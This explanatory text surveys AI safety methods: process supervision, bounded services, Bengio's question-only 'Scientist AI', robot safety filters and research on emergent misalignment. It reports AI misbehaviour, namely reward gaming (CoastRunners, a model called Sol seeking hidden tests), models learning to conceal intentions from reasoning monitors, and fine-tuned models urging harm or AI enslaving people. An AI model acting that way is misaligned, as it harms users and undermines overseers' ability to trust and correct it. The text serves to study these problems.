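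Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays opponents with the same blind spot gets no feedback that would correct it. This would be a direct drawback of learning without human games, since human players learn early to protect large groups. But nobody has trained a program as strong as KataGo from human games and attacked it in the same way, so the explanation is still a guess. AlphaStar's exploiters, programs trained only to beat the main one, were meant to address this problem during training.

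### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

People can also check a language model by reading the reasoning it writes out. Developers can reward each step that a person approves, rather than only the final answer. This teaches the model which ways of reaching an answer are acceptable.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two approaches on school arithmetic problems. The researchers counted wrong answers and had people look for faulty steps in the solutions that reached the right answer.

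Training only on final answers and training with feedback on steps led to similar numbers of wrong answers. But among the solutions with right answers, 12.4 per cent had a faulty step under the first approach, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best model under the second. These figures are rough. They fall to 2.1 and 0.5 per cent if both human raters must judge a step faulty, and rise to 22.8 and 7.1 per cent if one rater is enough.

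It isn't clear that the step rewards caused the difference. The model with step feedback had started by imitating solutions written by people, while the other had seen only five worked examples. When a model started from the human solutions and then trained only on final answers, its rate of faulty steps was 3.7 per cent when a second model, also trained only on final answers, chose among its solutions. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from imitating the human solutions.

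*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment at OpenAI with harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers trained a model to predict the labels. The model scored a new solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with ten steps, each 98 per cent likely to be correct, scores 0.82. If one step is only 30 per cent likely to be correct, the score falls to 0.25, and the reader can see which step is responsible.

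The researchers used these scores to choose the best of many solutions to each problem, and the chosen solution was right 78.2 per cent of the time. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing by steps was right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent when a similar model that had learned only from final answers made the choice. But they didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment shows that feedback on steps helps pick out good solutions but doesn't show that it makes a model reason more readably.

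The method's obvious drawback is that it used 800,000 labels. The labels are also less useful than they seem for judging unfinished work, because every step so far can be correct without bringing the model closer to a solution. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) makes this point about choosing between unfinished solutions. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes it as an open question whether the method works as well in fields such as medicine and law, where errors are less clear-cut than in mathematics.

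Labelling each step could also limit discovery. Lightman and colleagues told their labellers to mark a step as negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. A strange step that later turns out to be brilliant might look unreasonable, so training on such labels could discourage it. Silver and Sutton described this limit for human ratings, and here it applies to every step.

Rewarding approved reasoning can make a model harder to monitor. If developers penalise a model for writing that it will look for the hidden tests, it may stop looking for them, or it may keep looking without mentioning it. METR praised OpenAI for not training Sol against its written reasoning, because such training puts pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt. It would worry more about a future model that seemed much better behaved, since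 that model might only have learned to avoid detection.

The benefit therefore depends on what developers reward. Rewarding a model when each line of algebra follows from the one before is fairly safe, because wording can't make a false step true. Rewarding it for sounding honest is much riskier.

### Many bounded services

Some researchers would rather limit what each system is for than try to understand how it works. The engineer Eric Drexler made the best-known case for this in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could become extremely capable as a large collection of services, without anyone building a single system that pursues goals of its own. Each service, including those that develop new services, would do a bounded task with limited resources and time.

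For example, a city that wanted a new tram line could use one service to forecast passenger numbers, another to propose routes and a third to check the proposals for errors. People would choose the route. None of the services would need a goal of getting the line built, and the city could replace any of them or compare it with a competing service.

A narrow system can still behave badly, but its narrowness limits the harm a failure can do. It also makes the failure easier to recognise, because people know what the system was supposed to achieve. The agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners gamed its reward, but it could do nothing worse than wreck a simulated boat. KataGo plays only Go, so even its surprising mistakes can only lose it a game.

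The weak point is the connection between services. If software passes the forecast to the route planner, the route to a purchasing service and the bill to a bank, with nobody checking in between, the combined system acts much like one agent. Each part may do its task correctly, but nobody has tested how they behave together.

### A system that only answers questions

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his co-authors propose a different approach. Their "Scientist AI" would try to explain the world and answer questions about it, but it would lack *agency*, meaning that it would not choose actions to bring about some result. It would not be a specialist, because it could know about everything. People could use it for research, as a check on other AI systems, and to work out how to build more capable AI safely.

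Even a system that only answers questions can affect the world through its answers. Suppose a system is rewarded for accurately forecasting whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 5 per cent chance, customers stay calm and the bank fails 5 per cent of the time. If it announces 99 per cent, customers panic and the bank fails 99 per cent of the time. Both forecasts give the right probability, but the second has a smaller average squared error, about 0.01 compared with about 0.05, so training on accuracy would favour the forecast that causes the panic.

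Bengio and his co-authors suggest two ways to prevent this. One is to fix the training objective so that it does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world. The other is to ask only counterfactual questions, such as how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody ever saw the forecast. The system then gains nothing by forecasting a panic, because the question assumes that nobody sees the forecast and panics. No one has shown that these proposals would work for a system more capable than people.

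The usual reply to both Drexler and Bengio is that people will prefer agents because agents get more done. An agent can carry out work that a forecaster could only recommend to a company. Letting a model make more decisions can also improve its results. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did better on web browsing after it began filtering the output of its own tools. Lightman and colleagues mention "pressure to deploy the most capable model" as a general obstacle to adopting safer methods that reduce performance.

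This reply is about what people will choose, so it could be correct even if Drexler and Bengio are right about the risks. It is weaker where buyers can be held responsible for accidents. A hospital may well prefer a tool that only suggests a diagnosis. But a company whose competitors use agents will find it hard to wait for a person to approve every step.

### When narrow training changes everything else

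Fine-tuning a general model for a narrow task can affect its behavior far outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, which it did more than 80 per cent of the time. It also changed in ways that had nothing to do with code, which the researchers call *emergent misalignment*. When someone said they were bored, it suggested taking expired medicine. When someone complained about a husband, it suggested hiring a killer. When asked about AI, it wrote that AI should enslave people. The researchers asked eight such questions many times and had another copy of GPT-4o rate the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model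 gave harmful answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 per cent.

Control experiments help explain it. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the users had asked for it, say for a class on security, so the code alone wasn't responsible. Betley and colleagues think the model picked up the apparent intention behind the answers, which was to harm someone who had asked for help. They don't claim to know exactly how this happens.

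Other groups have found the same effect with other data. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports led to harmful answers up to 40 per cent of the time, in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on examples of specification gaming in harmless tasks also produced the effect. A language model wrote at least part of the training data in most of these experiments, so it is less certain that ordinary human mistakes would have the same effect.

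Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues confirmed in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026) that the effect varies a lot from one question to another. They also tried different training schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. Betley and colleagues similarly saw no easy point at which to stop training early. Other remedies look more promising. In one study the effect appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the examples were insecure, and further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced it.

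Emergent misalignment arose after researchers taught a model to write insecure code by demonstration, so a taught strategy can also have results that nobody predicted. A fine-tuned generalist isn't narrow in Drexler's sense, because it still answers questions about husbands and medicine, which a program built only to write code could not do. A company that fine-tunes a general model for one job should therefore test it on other subjects too, or prevent customers from asking about them.

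### Filtering actions instead of choosing them

A *safety filter* is a program that sits between a robot's policy and its motors. It lets safe actions through and changes unsafe ones as little as possible, so the policy still determines the strategy. The filter in the tomato-carrying experiment worked roughly this way, although it also guided the movement.

Many filters use a *control barrier function*. This is a number *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, such as the distance to a wall. If the policy proposes action *u*₀, the filter picks the action *u* that

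minimises ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*

where α is a constant. With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the wall may approach it at no more than 2 metres a second, and at half a metre it may approach at no more than half a metre a second. The permitted speed shrinks to zero as the robot gets closer, so it never reaches the wall. The filter has no effect on a robot that drives alongside the wall or away from it.

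A safety filter can work even when the policy it protects is poor. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a driving policy that had not finished training averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in four traffic scenarios. With the filter, it had none, though each scenario had only five runs of 30 seconds.

Moving obstacles are harder to avoid than stationary ones. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes a safety filter for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements.

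| Share of attempts | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Task completed | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Task completed safely | 29.35% | 50.43% |

The filter prevented more than half of the collisions without a significant loss in completed tasks, and the robot still found its own way to do each task. But it collided in more than a quarter of its attempts, which would be unacceptable near people. (If only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard counts, the rates fall from 53.85 to 13.17 per cent.)

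Filters can also reduce performance. *SAGE* (2026) reports on simulated robots that carry a load together. A filter cut collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand time steps, but the success rate fell from 67.3 to 59.3 per cent. The policy had learned movements that the filter then kept changing. A policy trained with the filter in mind succeeded 71.0 per cent of the time, more often than the original policy did without the filter, and had 0.5 collisions per thousand steps.

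*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) examines when a safety filter has to reduce a robot's performance. An ideal filter would block an action only if it led to a state from which the robot could no longer be sure of staying safe. The best safe policy never takes such an action, so an ideal filter would not rule out that policy, though a stricter one might.

A filter's guarantee depends on assumptions, as the braking rule does. The calculation with the wall assumes that the robot moves at the speed the filter sets. In *VLPSA* (2026), this assumption failed when a simulated robot arm touched something the filter had not accounted for, which pushed the arm off course and sometimes into a collision. The filter also lost much of its benefit when it did not account for the object in the robot's hand.

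For complicated robots, nobody can write down the full set of safe states, so researchers train a network to estimate it. *FAITH* (2026) uses a learned filter on a humanoid robot with 29 joints, which kept its balance after a light push while avoiding nearby boxes. The paper acknowledges that errors in learning leave the filter without a formal guarantee. Engineers therefore have to test it like any other learned system, though it has the simpler job of recognising danger.

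Filters are even harder to build for language models. A robot's distance from a wall is easy to define and measure, but there is no similar number for how close an email is to being deceptive. Developers can still restrict which files a model may open or how much money it may spend. Those limits are simple enough to inspect, and the model can still use any method that stays within them.
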